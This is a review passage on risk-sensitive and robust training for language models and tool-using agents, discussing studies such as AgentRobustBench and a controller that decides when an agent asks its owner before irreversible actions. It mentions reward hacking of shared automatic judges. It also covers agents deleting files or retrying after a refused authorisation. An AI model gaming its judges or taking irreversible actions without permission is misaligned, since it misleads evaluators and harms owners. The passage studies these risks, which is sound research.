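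The test prompts also resembled the training prompts, because Liu and colleagues trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the rest. A good tail score on such prompts gives little information about how a model would respond to unfamiliar ones, such as prompts in another language or requests for a kind of harm absent from the data.

The scores also depend on automatic judges. Liu and colleagues used the same judges for training and evaluation, which they acknowledge leaves room for reward hacking. As a check, they had another language model compare the responses. It ranked the separate models narrowly above the risk-conditioned one in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the risk-conditioned model above the best of five in 10 of 12. This broadly agrees with the main results, but human judges have not yet compared the responses.

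### Agents that use tools

In the text experiments, each episode ends after one response, so a toxic sentence earns a low score but does not affect the next prompt. An agent that uses tools, for example to edit files or operate a website, can make changes that affect everything afterwards. The result of a tool call is also uncertain, so transition probabilities matter again.

Few experiments apply risk-sensitive or robust objectives to language-model agents. *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026) builds CVaR into the training objective of an agent that operates websites, to discourage sequences of actions that often fail. It notes that researchers rarely apply such methods to these agents. No published experiment appears to train a tool-using language model against the worst environment in an ambiguity set, or to compare a risk-sensitive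 agent with a robust one in an unfamiliar environment.

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary agents under changed conditions, using 21 models and 199 tasks disturbed in 22 ways. Typing errors and rewordings lowered accuracy by less than 5%, misleading information about the tools by about 40%, and runtime errors in the tools by about 30%. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on disturbed examples that did not include runtime errors. The model still recovered about 27% of the accuracy lost to runtime errors, and its accuracy on undisturbed tasks was about the same as after ordinary training (0.643 compared with 0.638).

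That training draws the disturbances at random and maximises the average reward, as *EPOpt* did with ε = 1, so it doesn't optimise for the worst case. The benchmark also rewards persistence more than caution. In the runtime tests, the first tool call returns an error, and a model earns full credit if it tries again with the correct tool. One of these errors says that authorisation was refused, and a cautious agent might reasonably stop and ask at that point.

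Mistakes matter more in tasks with many steps. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) varies users' requests, the available tools, the tools' outputs and the task domain. It points out that an early misreading can lead to a chain of wrong tool calls, each making the next more likely. Zhou and colleagues' single-step tasks cannot show this effect.

*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) is closest to the earlier example of an agent that can delete a folder immediately or ask its owner first. It trains a controller that controls when an unchanged language model asks the user, searches for information or makes an irreversible change. The method produces training data by saving the environment's state and trying different actions from it. It accounts for the expected cost of the interaction and the probability that the environment accepts an irreversible action without the required permission.

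These two quantities are ordinary expectations under the simulated runs, so the caution comes from penalising a named kind of mistake, without a risk measure or an ambiguity set. In the server example, deletion returned 7.9 on average and asking returned 6.9, so the agent asks if deleting without permission carries a penalty of more than 1. If the agent were wrongly certain that the folder was worthless, it would expect 10 from deletion and 7 from asking, and a penalty of more than 3 would still make it ask. No choice of α would make it ask under that belief. However, the controller has to recognise that an action is irreversible, which is hardest with an unfamiliar tool. The experimenters could also use the saved states to undo every mistake during training, which the owner of a real server may be unable to do.
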